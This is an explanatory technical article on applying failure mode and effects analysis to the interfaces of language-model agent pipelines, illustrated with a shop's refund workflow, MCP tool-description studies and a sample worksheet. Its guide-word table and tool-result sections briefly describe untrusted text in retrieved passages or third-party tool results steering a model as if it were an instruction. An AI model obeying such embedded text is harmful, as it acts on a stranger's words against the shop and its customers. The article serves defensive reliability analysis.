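# Interface failure analysis of language-model agent and tool-use pipelines

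## What is an agent pipeline, and what does failure mode and effects analysis do?

An agent pipeline is a system in which language models, search components and software tools pass their outputs to one another to complete a task. A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it is given, and engineers call it an agent when it can also choose actions, such as querying a database. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a much older engineering method in which analysts list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace the effects of each failure. Interface failure analysis applies this method to the exchanges between the parts.

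A pipeline can give a wrong result because one part is faulty, because two working parts are mismatched, or because of the way many parts behave together. An engineer who knows which cause is most common can decide whether to look for a better model, rewrite the messages between parts, or test the whole system at once.

### One request through a pipeline

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The message goes to the orchestrator, an ordinary program that decides which part of the pipeline runs next and what text that part receives. The orchestrator passes the complaint to a retriever, a component that searches the shop's documents for the passages most similar to the text it receives. Here it finds some paragraphs of the returns policy.

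The orchestrator then assembles the model's input from the standing instructions, the customer's message and the policy passages. The input has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. If it does not fit, a rule in the orchestrator determines what to leave out.

To get the order record, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and fills in its arguments. The tool's developer supplies a schema, which lists the permitted arguments and their types. For example, the schema might require the order number to be a string of eight digits. The schema constrains only the form of the call, so it cannot ensure that the order number belongs to this customer. The tool runs the query and returns a tool result, such as a price and a delivery date, and the orchestrator adds it to the context window as more text for the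 model to process.

Memory is a store that outlasts a single step or conversation. It might hold a note that the shop promised this customer a replacement last week. With the policy, the order and the note in its context, the model concludes that a refund is due and hands the case to a second agent. That agent has its own instructions and access to the payment system, but its only information about the case is the handoff message. Before any money moves, a verifier (a model, test or program that checks another part's output before use) compares the proposed amount with the order. The trace of the run is the recorded sequence of messages, calls and results.

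Each exchange in the pipeline relies on a contract, which is the set of assumptions the sender and receiver each make about format, meaning, timing, authority and state (what has already happened). Developers write down some of these assumptions, as in the schema, but leave many unwritten.

If the customer gets the wrong amount, the error could have entered at almost any of these steps. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) describes this as a critical difficulty of sequential pipelines, because a failure in the final output is not enough to identify the agent responsible. The paper also cites earlier work in which multi-agent systems did worse than simpler single-agent ones because of coordination overhead and errors that cascade from step to step. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) focuses on failure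 modes that arise from interactions between agents, and links each one to the kinds of multi-agent setting where it is most likely to appear.

### How FMEA works

Writers disagree about where FMEA came from. Barsalou's *75 Years of FMEAs* (2024) dates it to 1949 and notes that some authors credit Ford with creating it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. SAE's *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001) places the first formal methods in the early 1960s, when the aerospace industry began to demand them. A United States military standard of 1974 and its later revisions then set the basic approach. The 1980 revision, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), is still a common reference, although the department later withdrew it.

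The analysis works from the bottom up. An analyst takes one item, asks how it could fail, and traces each failure through three levels: the local effect on the item, the effect on the next higher level, and the end effect on the whole system. If the retriever returns an empty list, the local effect is that no policy text arrives. At the next level, the model answers from its general training, and the end effect may be a refund that the shop's policy forbids. Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from a bad outcome back to its possible causes.

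A failure mode is how something fails, and a failure cause is why it fails. For example, "no passages returned" is a failure mode, and "the search index was offline" is one of its causes.

Each failure mode gets a row on a worksheet. Lindsey (2024), in *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment*, a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, uses columns for an identifier, the element and its function, the failure mode, its causes, the likelihood, the effects at the three levels, the severity, the available means of detection, prevention and mitigation, and comments. Three of these columns carry ratings, and their product is the risk priority number:

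$$\text{RPN} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detection}$$

On Lindsey's scales, each rating runs from 1 to 5, so their product runs from 1 to 125. Severity 5 means that the mission cannot meet its minimum criteria for success. Occurrence 5 means that the probability of failure is above 50%, and occurrence 1 means that it is between 0.1% and 2%. The detection scale is easy to misread because a high rating is bad. Detection 5 means that nothing will detect, prevent or mitigate the failure.

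The product sorts failures only roughly. A failure with severity 4, occurrence 2 and detection 5 scores 40, the same as one with severity 5, occurrence 4 and detection 2, although the first is rare and silent and the second is frequent, grave and fairly easy to catch. Scales also differ between documents. In an undated draft of NASA's *Standard for Performing a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, occurrence and mitigation run to 10 and the severity formula can reach 100, so a score of 120 would be close to the maximum under Lindsey's scheme but very low under the draft's. SAE warns that the ranking is "substantially subjective" and advises care with any decision that relies on the numbers.

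In FMEA, the analyst also considers only one failure at a time, a rule that matters a great deal for pipelines. The Department of Defense told analysts to treat each item failure as the only one in the system, and the NASA draft adds the assumption that all inputs to the item under analysis are within specification. The rule keeps the work manageable, because 50 failure modes take 50 rows, while analyzing every pair would add 1,225 more.

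The price, according to SAE, is limited insight into the effects of multiple failures and into latent defects of timing and sequencing.

The rule of analyzing one failure at a time already had exceptions by 1980. If a single failure was undetectable, the Department of Defense standard required the analyst to add a second failure and ask whether the two together could be critical or catastrophic. If there was a safety or back-up item, the analyst also had to include the conditions that created the need for it. A verifier is a safety item in this sense. A verifier that approves everything does no visible harm until a wrong refund reaches it, so analyzing its failure in isolation would show almost no effect. Combined failures need a separate treatment.

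Engineers have recently begun to apply the method to AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that connects failure modes to causes, observable signals and controls. It lists tool and interface failures, such as timeouts and changed schemas, separately from model failures such as hallucination (false or unfounded output). For multi-agent systems, it adds communication failures and emergent collective behaviour. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses FMEA to rank failures that monitoring has already flagged in agentic systems. Its risk score is the product of severity, probability and exposure. It omits the detection rating, which makes sense for failures already detected.

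### From parts to exchanges

The 1980 military standard excluded software, but later practice included it. In its guidance on software FMEA, NASA keeps the hardware procedure and replaces the hardware components with software components. This substitution matters because hardware and software fail differently. An analyst can speak of a failure rate over time for hardware because it wears out, but software does not, as the same guidance notes. A software defect is present from the start and has no effect until some input or sequence of events reaches it.

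SAE added the stricter condition that developers use only standardised languages and certified compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions), because software FMEA assumes that the design documents accurately represent the program that will run. A language model does not meet this condition, because its instructions are in ordinary English and no document specifies in detail what it will do with them. Analysts can still examine the tool code line by line, but they cannot do the same for the model.

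Interface FMEA requires less information about the components. SAE defines it as an analysis of failures in the interconnections between hardware or software elements, and sees its advantage as letting analysts begin before the detailed design of the connected subsystems exists. For a pipeline, this means they can do the analysis without knowing how the model works internally. In the software version, they postulate failures of the message itself and trace the effects on the system. The forms in the NASA draft reflect this change in the unit of analysis, since they differ mainly in what goes in the first column.

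| Type of FMEA | Unit in the first column | Counterpart in the refund pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Subsystem or component | The retriever |
| Design (detailed) | Piece part | One line of the order tool's code |
| Interface | Signal between components | The passages sent from retriever to model |
| Software | Functional block | The routine that computes the refund |

Mayoral and Smith (2009), in *Extending FMECA to System of Systems (SoS) Interfaces*, took this furthest. (FMECA is FMEA with an added ranking by criticality, and a system of systems is a whole whose members are complete systems themselves.) They focus on cases where neither system A nor system B has failed by its own definition, yet B does not process some of A's output because A's specification allows output outside the range B is designed to accept. Analyzing each system separately finds nothing wrong.

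They rank such interfaces with a criticality number:

$$C_{SoS} = \gamma \cdot \beta \cdot \Pr(\text{LOI})$$

Pr(LOI), the probability of "loss of input", is the chance that the output does not match what the receiver accepts. The factor β is the probability that the receiver then loses its function, and γ the probability that the whole mission fails as a result. If the receiver has a fixed upper limit T and the sender's output varies with density f, the chance of a mismatch is the part of the distribution that lies above the limit:

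$$\Pr(\text{LOI}) = \int_T^\infty f(x)\,dx$$

If the limit varies too, the calculation averages over both distributions.

In the shop example, suppose the orchestrator reserves a fixed amount of space for policy passages and cuts off whatever does not fit. Suppose also that 10% of the retriever's results are too long, that half of those cuts remove the passage the answer depends on, and that the customer then gets a wrong decision 80% of the time. With these made-up figures, the criticality is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, so one request in 25 leads to a wrong decision in this way, even though the retriever and the model both work as designed.

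Mayoral and Smith presented a concept rather than field results, and said the failure rates still needed validation on real systems. They excluded the combined effects of several degraded inputs. Their catalogue of faults covers voltages, frequencies and port settings, and deliberately omits the upper layers of network communication (sessions, data representation and applications). Nearly everything that the parts of an agent pipeline exchange belongs to those upper layers, so their idea applies to agent pipelines, but the list of faults has to come from elsewhere.

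### Three kinds of failure and how to tell them apart

The distinction between faulty parts and faulty connections is an old one in software. *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2022) summarises a 1991 study by Takeshi Nakajo and Hitoshi Kume, which traced some major error patterns to misunderstood interfaces and others to misconceptions about what a system or module was supposed to do. Structured analysis and design methods were effective against the interface errors but not against the misconceptions. Keeping the two categories separate is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

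A component fault occurs when a part breaks its own specification although its input was valid. To test for one, the analyst confirms that the exact input the part received was valid, then runs the part alone on that input. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so one rerun is not enough to judge by, and the analyst has to compare the error rate over many runs with the rate the specification allows. For example, a kettle arrives on 1 March, the customer complains on 20 March, and the policy allows 30 days, but the model refuses the refund because it miscounts the interval as 39 days.

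An interface mismatch occurs when each part meets its own specification but the exchange fails because their assumptions differ. To identify one, the analyst compares the two specifications and looks for something that the sender is allowed to send but the receiver will reject, drop or misread. If a small translation step between the parts would fix the failure without changing either part, that strongly confirms a mismatch. For example, the order tool reports prices in cents, as documented, but the refund agent is instructed to treat prices as dollars, so a kettle that cost $45.50 produces a refund of $4,550.

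An emergent interaction is a failure that several parts produce jointly over time, with no single part or exchange out of specification. If the other two tests leave a failure unclassified, the analyst should use this label only after reproducing the failure by running the parts together and making it disappear by changing how often or in what order they act. For example, suppose the order database slows down. The orchestrator may attempt a step three times, the model may call the tool three times within each attempt, and the tool may query the database three times within each call. One customer's request can now generate 27 queries, and the extra load keeps the database slow even though every part stays within its limit and every message is well formed.

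### A case the tests do not settle

Suppose the shop shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14 in January. The retriever returns both versions of the policy because both closely resemble the query. The older version ends with its expiry date, 31 December. The model applies the older version and grants a refund the shop no longer owes.

The retriever met its specification, which was to return the most similar passages. Whether the model met its own specification depends on the instruction it was given. If the instruction was "answer from the passages supplied", the model followed it, and the failure is an interface mismatch, because the model's task depended on current documents but the retriever was only required to return similar ones. If the instruction was "apply the shop's policy", an analyst could reasonably hold that this includes noticing an expiry date, and would record a component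 fault. Trying out repairs does not settle which classification is right, because a more careful model would have caught the expiry date and a date filter on the retriever would have removed the old passage.

Hardware engineers face a version of this problem and settle it by convention. In Lindsey's handbook, an element's failure can be a failure mode in a detailed analysis, but in an interface analysis it counts only as the cause of a failure mode. This convention works because the analyst declares the type of analysis before filling in the worksheet and the elements have written specifications. People who label agent pipeline traces often have only a prompt to go by. One team may file the expired policy under model error and another under missing information between parts, so their percentages will differ even if they read the same traces.

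## What can go wrong at each interface of an agent pipeline?

To classify a failure like the expired returns policy, an analyst has to know what each side of the exchange could expect from the other. The refund pipeline has five kinds of exchange: retriever to model, model to tool, tool to model, agent to agent, and present run to stored memory. At each of them, programs check some of these expectations and leave the rest unchecked.

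### Guide words

A guide word is a short prompt, such as "missing" or "late", that an analyst applies to each exchange to find failure modes. The practice comes from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A HAZOP team goes through the flows in a plant and asks what would happen if each were greater than intended, smaller, or in the wrong direction. In the mid-1990s, British researchers adapted the method to software as SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) and tried it out in case studies with British Aerospace.

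SHARD treats each transmission of information as a service that can fail in its provision, timing or value. Provision fails if an expected message does not arrive (omission) or a message arrives that a correct system would not have sent (commission). Timing fails if the message is early or late. A wrong value is coarse if the receiver can detect the error and subtle if it cannot. The table below gives these six failures plainer names and applies them to the order record that the shop's tool returns to the model. The last three rows are additions for natural language.

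| Guide word | Failure of the order record | Automatic check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The tool returns nothing | A time limit on the call |
| Unrequested | Another customer's order arrives as well | A comparison with the order number in the call |
| Early | The tool replies before the courier's damage report reaches the database | None, unless the record lists pending reports |
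| Late | The record arrives after the model has answered the customer | A time limit on the call |
| Detectably wrong | The delivery date is 32 March | A date parser |
| Plausibly wrong | The delivery date is 2 March, but the kettle arrived on 1 March | None |
| Same words, different meaning | "Total" includes delivery in the record but not in the model's instructions | None |
| Stale state | The record is a saved copy from before an earlier refund | A timestamp and an expiry rule |
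| Data treated as an instruction | Text in the customer's delivery note affects the model as if the shop had written it | None on the text itself, though code can cap the refund |

"Plausibly wrong" does not quite describe a failure caused by a word with two meanings, because the total in the record is correct by the tool's own definition. An analyst can find the failure only by comparing the two definitions, since checking the database would show no error.

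Stale state has a precedent in SHARD. An early version of its guide words covered shared data stores in which one process overwrites a value and others read whatever is there. If the writer is late, the readers carry on with old data instead of waiting. A pipeline's memory works the same way, and stale state should have its own guide word because the delay is not visible from the reader's side.

The last addition exists because a language model receives its instructions and data as a single stretch of text. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025), a conceptual taxonomy of fifteen failure modes, attributes the problem to pipelines that simply join untrusted text to the prompt. Vinay describes deliberate attacks, but the same failure can happen by accident. For example, a policy passage written for warehouse staff may contain the sentence "issue a replacement and close the case", and the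 model may follow it.

SHARD's history is a reason to keep the list of guide words short. Its developers began with a detailed table that had separate entries for each combination of communication protocol and data type. Analysts kept thinking of important deviations that fit no entry, so the developers went back to a small set of general words.

### Mismatches of form and mismatches of meaning

A parser is a program that checks whether text follows formal rules and extracts its contents. It can catch a mismatch of form in the shop's order numbers, such as a missing digit, but not a mismatch of meaning, such as another customer's number. Vinay describes outputs with a mismatch of meaning as "syntactically valid but semantically incompatible" and notes that they lead to silent failures.

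Format errors used to stop many multi-agent runs outright. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) reimplemented more than 20 multi-agent methods in one code base and noticed that one of them, AgentVerse, did very badly with small models. AgentVerse starts by having a model recruit a team by listing a set number of agents in an exact format that a program can read. When AgentVerse ran on Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model from 2024, format errors accounted for 57.44% of failures on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 52.89% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 22.34%, although the published shares for that test add up to 102%. All the other failures were wrong answers.

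These format errors are component faults by the definitions used here, because the prompt specified the format and the model did not follow it. They also depended on the interface, since a more tolerant parser would have rescued some of the runs. Huang and colleagues recommend either making models follow formats more closely or relaxing the formats.

Their study also shows a large mismatch between a pipeline's output and the program that grades it. With a bigger model, Llama-3.3-70B, AgentVerse scored 79.0% on MATH when a language model extracted the final answer and compared it with the correct one, but 25.6% under a rule-based grader. In a manual check, the language-model graders agreed with human judges more than 98% of the time, while the best rule-based grader reached only 65%. Most of the apparent drop therefore came from the rule-based grader failing to recognize correct answers, so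 a strict grader can count its own errors as pipeline failures.

### What the standard protocols settle

Developers used to write a custom connection for every pair of application and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, replaces these with a common set of rules. A tool's developer wraps it in an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools to any application that follows the protocol. The application and the server first agree on a protocol version and on the features both support. The application then requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input schema. Calls and results are sent as messages in a fixed format. The protocol also covers how the two programs connect and how a server checks who is calling.

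MCP requires a tool's schema to be machine-readable, but the description is free text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *From Docs to Descriptions* that MCP deliberately leaves descriptions loosely constrained so that developers can use the protocol for many kinds of tool. They collected 10,831 MCP servers and had gpt-4o-mini compare the tools' descriptions with the code. The model flagged 203 cases in which the description gave the wrong type for a parameter and 3,449 in which it gave the wrong meaning.

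A ratio of 17 to 1 is roughly what we would expect if errors of form get fixed and errors of meaning do not. A wrong type tends to make the first test call fail, whereas a wrong meaning still produces a result. The exact counts may be inaccurate because a small model from 2024 did the labelling. They also cover documentation, so they do not measure how often current models produce badly formed output.

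A protocol does not guarantee good form in practice either. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, searched GitHub and found 13,555 repositories with an MCP server. They kept 279 after removing unpopular projects, tutorials and the like. These had 3,282 usable bug reports, 407 of which concerned MCP itself. Two of the researchers read all 407 and assigned 419 labels, since some reports described several faults and others could not be diagnosed.

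| Where the fault arose | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between server and tool | 31.74% | A tool's declared parameters do not match the inputs it receives |
| Between server and host (the application that uses it) | 28.64% | The host sends a request before the server has started up |
| In the server's own setup | 27.45% | A required software package is missing |
| Documentation | 6.92% | |
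| General programming | 5.25% | |

Taraghi and colleagues conclude that MCP faults concentrate at the boundaries between components, but the design of their study makes that result likely. An MCP server's job is to connect components, the researchers named their categories after boundaries, and they excluded faults that originate in the language model. Many of the setup faults are also ordinary installation problems, such as the 49 involving missing or incompatible packages.

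Only about 12% of the larger set of bug reports concerned MCP, and the biggest group, with 457 reports, was about user interfaces. The researchers counted some related problems elsewhere, including 66 reports about data types and schemas, so the 12% doesn't cover all interface faults.

Agent2Agent (A2A) addresses exchanges between agents. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming, describes A2A as a pattern in which specialised agents delegate tasks, exchange information, and combine and refine their results. A standard way to delegate a task does not determine what the receiving agent needs to know about it. For example, the shop's first agent could send the payment agent a valid request that leaves out last week's promise of a replacement.

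### Retriever to model

The retriever's contract with the model is that the passages should be relevant, current, consistent with one another and sufficient to answer the question, and that the model should base its answer on them. Programs enforce the number of passages, their maximum length and sometimes a minimum similarity to the query.

Nothing ensures that the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer the question, and similarity is a poor substitute for sufficiency. Suppose the closest match to the kettle complaint is the sentence "For goods that arrive damaged, see section 7." It resembles the complaint but contains no rule. A retriever that always returns the five most similar passages will return five even if none of them answers the question, so the model gets what looks like a normal result when the information it needs is missing.

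Retrieved passages can also conflict, as the shop's old and new refund periods do. Similarity scores do not show which passage has authority. The orchestrator can pass the model each document's date and status, if someone recorded them.

The context window can also remove text that the retriever found. Vinay points out that this loss produces no failure signal, because the model has no access to the missing text. An instruction can disappear in the same way, and the system then behaves as if it had never been given.

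An analyst can test this interface by pasting the complete, current policy into the model's input and running the model again several times. If the answers become correct, the passages were the problem. If they stay wrong, the model probably misapplied the policy. Cases like the expired policy stay unclear because the original passages contained a clue.

The contract also has a gap in what the model can return. If the orchestrator accepts only "refund" or "no refund", the model has to guess when the passages are insufficient, and its guess will pass every format check. Adding a third value, "not enough information", lets the model report this, but it helps only if the orchestrator handles that value differently, such as by searching again or passing the case to a person.

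### Model to tool

In a tool call, the model has to choose the right tool and fill in arguments that mean what the tool's developer intended. The schema enforces the names and types of the arguments. The model cannot inspect the tool's code, so it relies on the description for everything else. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which presents a system for controlling robots, also points out that before the first call, the model knows what a tool does only from its definition.

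*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk with a tool that returns historical share prices. The tool's description offered a "period" parameter and said the caller could use "start and end" instead, but did not define those two parameters or give a date format. When asked what happened around last March, the model requested several years of prices. The call was valid and the data were correct, so the only symptoms were slow answers and rising costs. With a version of the tool that specified a start date, an end date and their format, the same model requested only the dates it needed.

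To find out how common such descriptions are, they examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. Three language models rated six aspects of each description from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a "smell", a software engineering term for a sign of poor quality that may or may not cause a bug. The shares were:

- limitations not stated: 89.8%
- no guidance on when to use the tool: 89.3%
- unclear parameters: 84.3%
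- too short or incomplete: 79.1%
- missing or poor examples: 77.9%
- unclear purpose: 56.0%

At least one smell appeared in 97.1% of the tool descriptions. Servers from companies such as PayPal and Microsoft did not differ significantly from volunteers' servers. PayPal's invoice tool, for instance, was described as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

The 97.1% figure overstates the problem because a tool description counts as defective if it falls short on any of the six aspects. One of these is examples, and the researchers later found that leaving them out did not significantly reduce performance. It is more worrying that more than half of the descriptions do not make the tool's purpose clear.

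Hasan and colleagues then rewrote the descriptions and ran four models on 231 tasks. The median gain in success rate across the models was 5.85 percentage points. Of the 24 combinations of model and subject area, 13 improved, 4 got worse, and the rest did not change or could not run. However, the median number of steps per task rose by 67.46%.

This experiment is good evidence for interface mismatches because the researchers changed only the text between the model and the tool. GPT-4.1 gained the most. Its success rate rose from 18.18% to 29.44%, so better descriptions removed about one in seven of its failures, but it still failed on about 70% of the tasks. Some of the remaining failures could be mismatches that a better description does not fix, but the result does not suggest that poor descriptions were the main obstacle for these models.

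The comparison is weaker for three of the four models, including GPT-4.1, because their "before" figures came from an earlier study that used a different search tool for the web tasks. The researchers ran both versions themselves only for the fourth model, Qwen3-Next, with shortened descriptions. Its success rate rose from 15.58% to 21.21%, and it needed fewer steps. This result is close to the median.

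Wording also affects which tool the model picks. Wang and colleagues generated different descriptions for identical tools, replaced the tools' names with random codes, and gave gpt-4o-mini 1,000 requests. The model chose a tool 17.8% of the time if its description clearly explained what it did and when to use it, and 6.2% of the time if it did not. When servers with the same function competed, the one with a good description won 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, by Faghih, Wang and colleagues, also found that some edits to a description can drastically increase how often models use a tool. A developer can therefore gain users by improving the text alone, and a poor tool with a persuasive description may be chosen over a good one.

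Some parts of the contract are too important to leave to a description. The robot-control system uses hooks, code that every call passes through on its way from the model to the tool. Its designers put rules about a single tool in that tool's description, and any rule they cannot trust the model to follow in a hook. In the shop, "use this tool only for damaged goods" could go in the description, but "never refund more than the customer paid" belongs in a hook, where it applies whatever the model writes.

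### Tool to model

A tool result should be true, complete, up to date and short enough for the context window, and it should identify errors as errors. Developers tend to specify results less carefully than calls. Wang and colleagues flagged 3,093 cases with no description of what the tool returns and 773 that did not mention side effects, such as changing a record. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026), a paper on the information agents work from, lists misread results and invented tool use among the consequences of poor tool definitions and badly formatted output.

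Taraghi and colleagues found only 18 faults in the handling of tool responses, about 4% of their labels. Seven involved responses that were too large, seven involved mismatched formats, three involved poor error reporting and one was a security problem. Yet 66.67% of the MCP developers they surveyed had encountered this type of fault, more than any other type. The 4% covers only bugs that were reported and closed, whereas the survey figure includes every respondent who had ever seen such a fault. This pattern would fit a fault that many developers encounter but few report, so a count of bug reports probably understates how common it is.

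Five further reports describe tools that logged an operation as successful although it had no effect. In the refund pipeline, the payment tool might return "refund issued" without moving any money. The message is well formed and arrives on time, so the failure can be detected only by checking the account separately. A lost reply is even harder to handle, because the model has no information about whether the payment went through.

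Errors in tool use can cause more failures than wrong final answers. Huang and colleagues ran OWL, a multi-agent system, with GPT-4.1 on GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. OWL failed on 66% of the tasks. Errors in tool use accounted for 45.0% of those failures and wrong final answers for 36.7%. Errors in tool use include both bad calls from the model and crashes in the tool, and the researchers recommend improving both the tools and how models handle them.

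Trust is another part of the contract that usually goes unwritten. *MCPShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting agents that use MCP, observes that when the same developer builds the agent and its tools, people usually assume that the tools' descriptions and results are trustworthy. That assumption no longer holds once the shop connects a third-party server. The server's results still enter the context window as text, next to the shop's own instructions. A schema can confirm that a field contains text, but it doesn't limit how that text influences the model.

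### Agent to agent

Many pipelines enforce only that a handoff message is text. The message should also contain everything the receiving agent needs, separate facts from guesses, and state what has already happened and what the receiving agent may do.

When agents write to each other in ordinary language, they can understand the same word differently. Suppose the first agent writes "I have checked the order; please refund the customer," meaning only that it looked up the price. The payment agent may pay only after someone has checked that the order belongs to the customer, and the message seems to meet this condition. If the order belongs to someone else, the shop pays the wrong person even though both agents followed their instructions.

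Vinay notes that language models rarely express uncertainty, and that both software and people downstream may skip verification because an assertion sounds authoritative. The third agent in a pipeline can therefore treat the first agent's guess as an established fact. An agent can also fail to pass on information it has, and the message then shows no sign of the omission.

In one of Vinay's failure modes, the agents' shared memory disappears or gets overwritten partway through a task, and they continue with different versions of what has happened. Each agent still produces sensible messages, so the failure shows up only in secondary symptoms such as repeated attempts or fewer completed tasks.

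Developers can make some of this meaning checkable by giving the handoff separate fields for the amount, the currency, the policy clause and the source of each fact. A parser will then detect a missing field, but it cannot check whether the contents are true. The first agent can fill in "ownership verified: yes" as easily as it wrote "checked", so the payment agent or a hook still has to compare the customer's account with the order.

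### Present run to stored memory

Information in memory should be true when the pipeline stores it, still be true when a later run reads it, and belong to the right customer. A database enforces the storage format and can restrict who reads which entry, but it doesn't detect when an entry becomes outdated. For example, if a note says a customer is owed a replacement kettle and nobody updates it after the kettle arrives, the next run may send a second one.

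Memory that a model writes can also carry errors into later runs. If a run wrongly concludes that the customer has a history of false claims and saves this as a note, later runs receive the note in the same form as a verified record, and the original evidence may be gone by then. Storing the source and date with each note at least lets a later run or a person check where it came from.

Taraghi and colleagues found two bug reports in which data leaked from one session into another, and one in which a server kept using old session information after the user switched projects. Three reports out of 407 suggest that such faults are rare in MCP servers, but some may go unreported because users are unlikely to notice a plausible answer that draws on the wrong session.

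A similar problem arises within a single long run, when the orchestrator has to drop old material from the context to make room. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding-agent system that replaces each tool result it removes with a short marker giving the number of lines and characters removed. In some configurations, the model also has a tool for retrieving the text. Unlike silent truncation, this approach leaves the model a sign that something is missing. The system also counts repeated calls with identical arguments and adds a reminder to the context, worded differently if the calls keep failing in the same way.

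## How is an interface FMEA of an agent pipeline carried out?

To carry out an interface FMEA, the analyst draws the blocks, lists the exchanges between them, writes down each contract, applies the guide words, traces each failure's effects, names what would detect it, rates it and chooses an action. The shop's refund pipeline is small enough to take through every step.

### Drawing the blocks and listing the exchanges

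Suppose the pipeline has six blocks. A retriever searches the refund policy. A planning agent reads the complaint, looks up the order and proposes a refund. The order tool returns order records, and the refund tool issues refunds. A checking agent reviews each proposal, and a human approver must also agree to any refund above $100. The orchestrator carries all the messages, so the analysis treats it as the connection between blocks and lists its rules for retries and time limits as causes of failures.

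An interface matrix lists the senders down the side and the receivers across the top. Each filled cell is an exchange to analyze.

| From / to | Retriever | Planning agent | Order tool | Checking agent | Human approver | Refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | – | Policy passages | | | | |
| Planning agent | Search query | – | Order number | Proposed refund | | |
| Order tool | | Order record | – | | | |
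| Checking agent | | Rejection | | – | Refund above $100 | Refund up to $100 |
| Human approver | | Refusal | | | – | Approved refund |
| Refund tool | | Payment result | | | | – |

Messages fill 11 of the 30 possible cells, and the empty cells also help show where errors can go unnoticed. The order tool sends nothing to the checking agent, so the checking agent sees only the figures the planning agent quotes. If the planning agent misreads the price, the checking agent will compare a wrong refund with the same wrong price and find that they match.

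A full analysis would add the customer and the bank as blocks. If another company supplies the refund tool, the shop can also use that company's own analysis. Under the European space standard, ECSS's *Failure modes, effects (and criticality) analysis (FMEA/FMECA)* (2009), the end effects in a supplier's analysis become failure modes in its customer's analysis (here, the shop's). For example, the supplier's worksheet could list "the tool sends no confirmation" as an end effect, and the shop's worksheet would then list it as a failure mode.

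### Writing the contracts

For each filled cell, the analyst writes down the receiver's side of the contract. Here are two contracts that the planning agent depends on:

| | Order record | Payment result |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Order number, total, list of earlier refunds | Status and refund number |
| Meaning | The total is in dollars | "Succeeded" means that the money has left the shop's account |
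| Timing | The record arrives within 5 seconds | The result arrives within 30 seconds |
| Authority | The record settles what the customer paid | Only this result can confirm a payment |
| State | The list includes every refund so far | A repeated request does not pay again |

The analyst then asks the sender's developer about the same points. The order tool's developer says that the total is in cents. The tool's documentation gives the unit, but the record contains only the number 4550, and the planning agent's instructions do not mention units. The refund tool's developer says that a repeated request pays the refund again. Both differences are interface mismatches, and the analyst has found them before running the pipeline.

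### Applying the guide words

Applying nine guide words to each of 11 exchanges gives 99 questions. Many of them reveal no problem. For example, a policy passage that arrives early does no harm. Others require knowledge of the payment system, the policy or the model's usual behavior, and few people know all three. Duphily (2009) makes the same point about spacecraft in *Space Vehicle Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA) Guide*, a handbook for American space programs, and assigns the work to a team of designers and reliability engineers.

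Language models can help the team think of more failures. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, models proposed 79 failure modes that earlier analyses of an automated radiotherapy planner had missed. Only three exceeded the researchers' high-risk threshold, a risk priority number of 125, and all three concerned unclear roles and accountability. The shop has a similar weak point where the checking agent passes a case to the human approver, because each may rely on the other to check the policy. Models are less useful for rating the failures. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) lists inconsistent severity, occurrence and detection scores among the models' limitations and recommends that people check the scores.

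The worksheet should list failure modes separately from their causes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) gives the example of a failed tool call, which could result from a wrong argument, an unavailable service, or a malformed response that the agent does not validate. Each cause needs a different repair, so a single entry for "tool failure" would not show which repair is needed.

### Tracing the effects

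Duphily's sample worksheet for the motor that unfolds a solar array has a "from" column and a "to" column, so that every row names both ends of a connection. One row covers a command signal that stays on after it should have stopped. Its cause is a short circuit in a transistor, and the safeguard is a circuit that cuts the power after one clock pulse. The shop's worksheet follows the same pattern. This half covers the effects of eight failures, most of them involving a kettle that cost $45.50:

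| Row | Exchange | Failure mode | Local effect | Next effect | End effect without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retriever to planning agent | Stale state: the passages come from last year's policy | The context contains an expired 30-day limit | The agent proposes a refund after the new 14-day limit | The shop pays $45.50 it does not owe |
| 2 | Retriever to planning agent | Missing: the search returns nothing, and the agent reads this as "no restriction" | The context contains no policy | The agent proposes a refund on an excluded item | The shop pays a refund its policy forbids |
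| 3 | Planning agent to order tool | Plausibly wrong: the order number is valid but belongs to another customer | The tool returns the other customer's record | The agent proposes a refund on the wrong order | A stranger receives the money |
| 4 | Order tool to planning agent | Same words, different meaning: the agent reads 4550 cents as $4,550 | The agent works from a wrong price | The agent proposes a refund of $4,550 | The shop pays 100 times the price |
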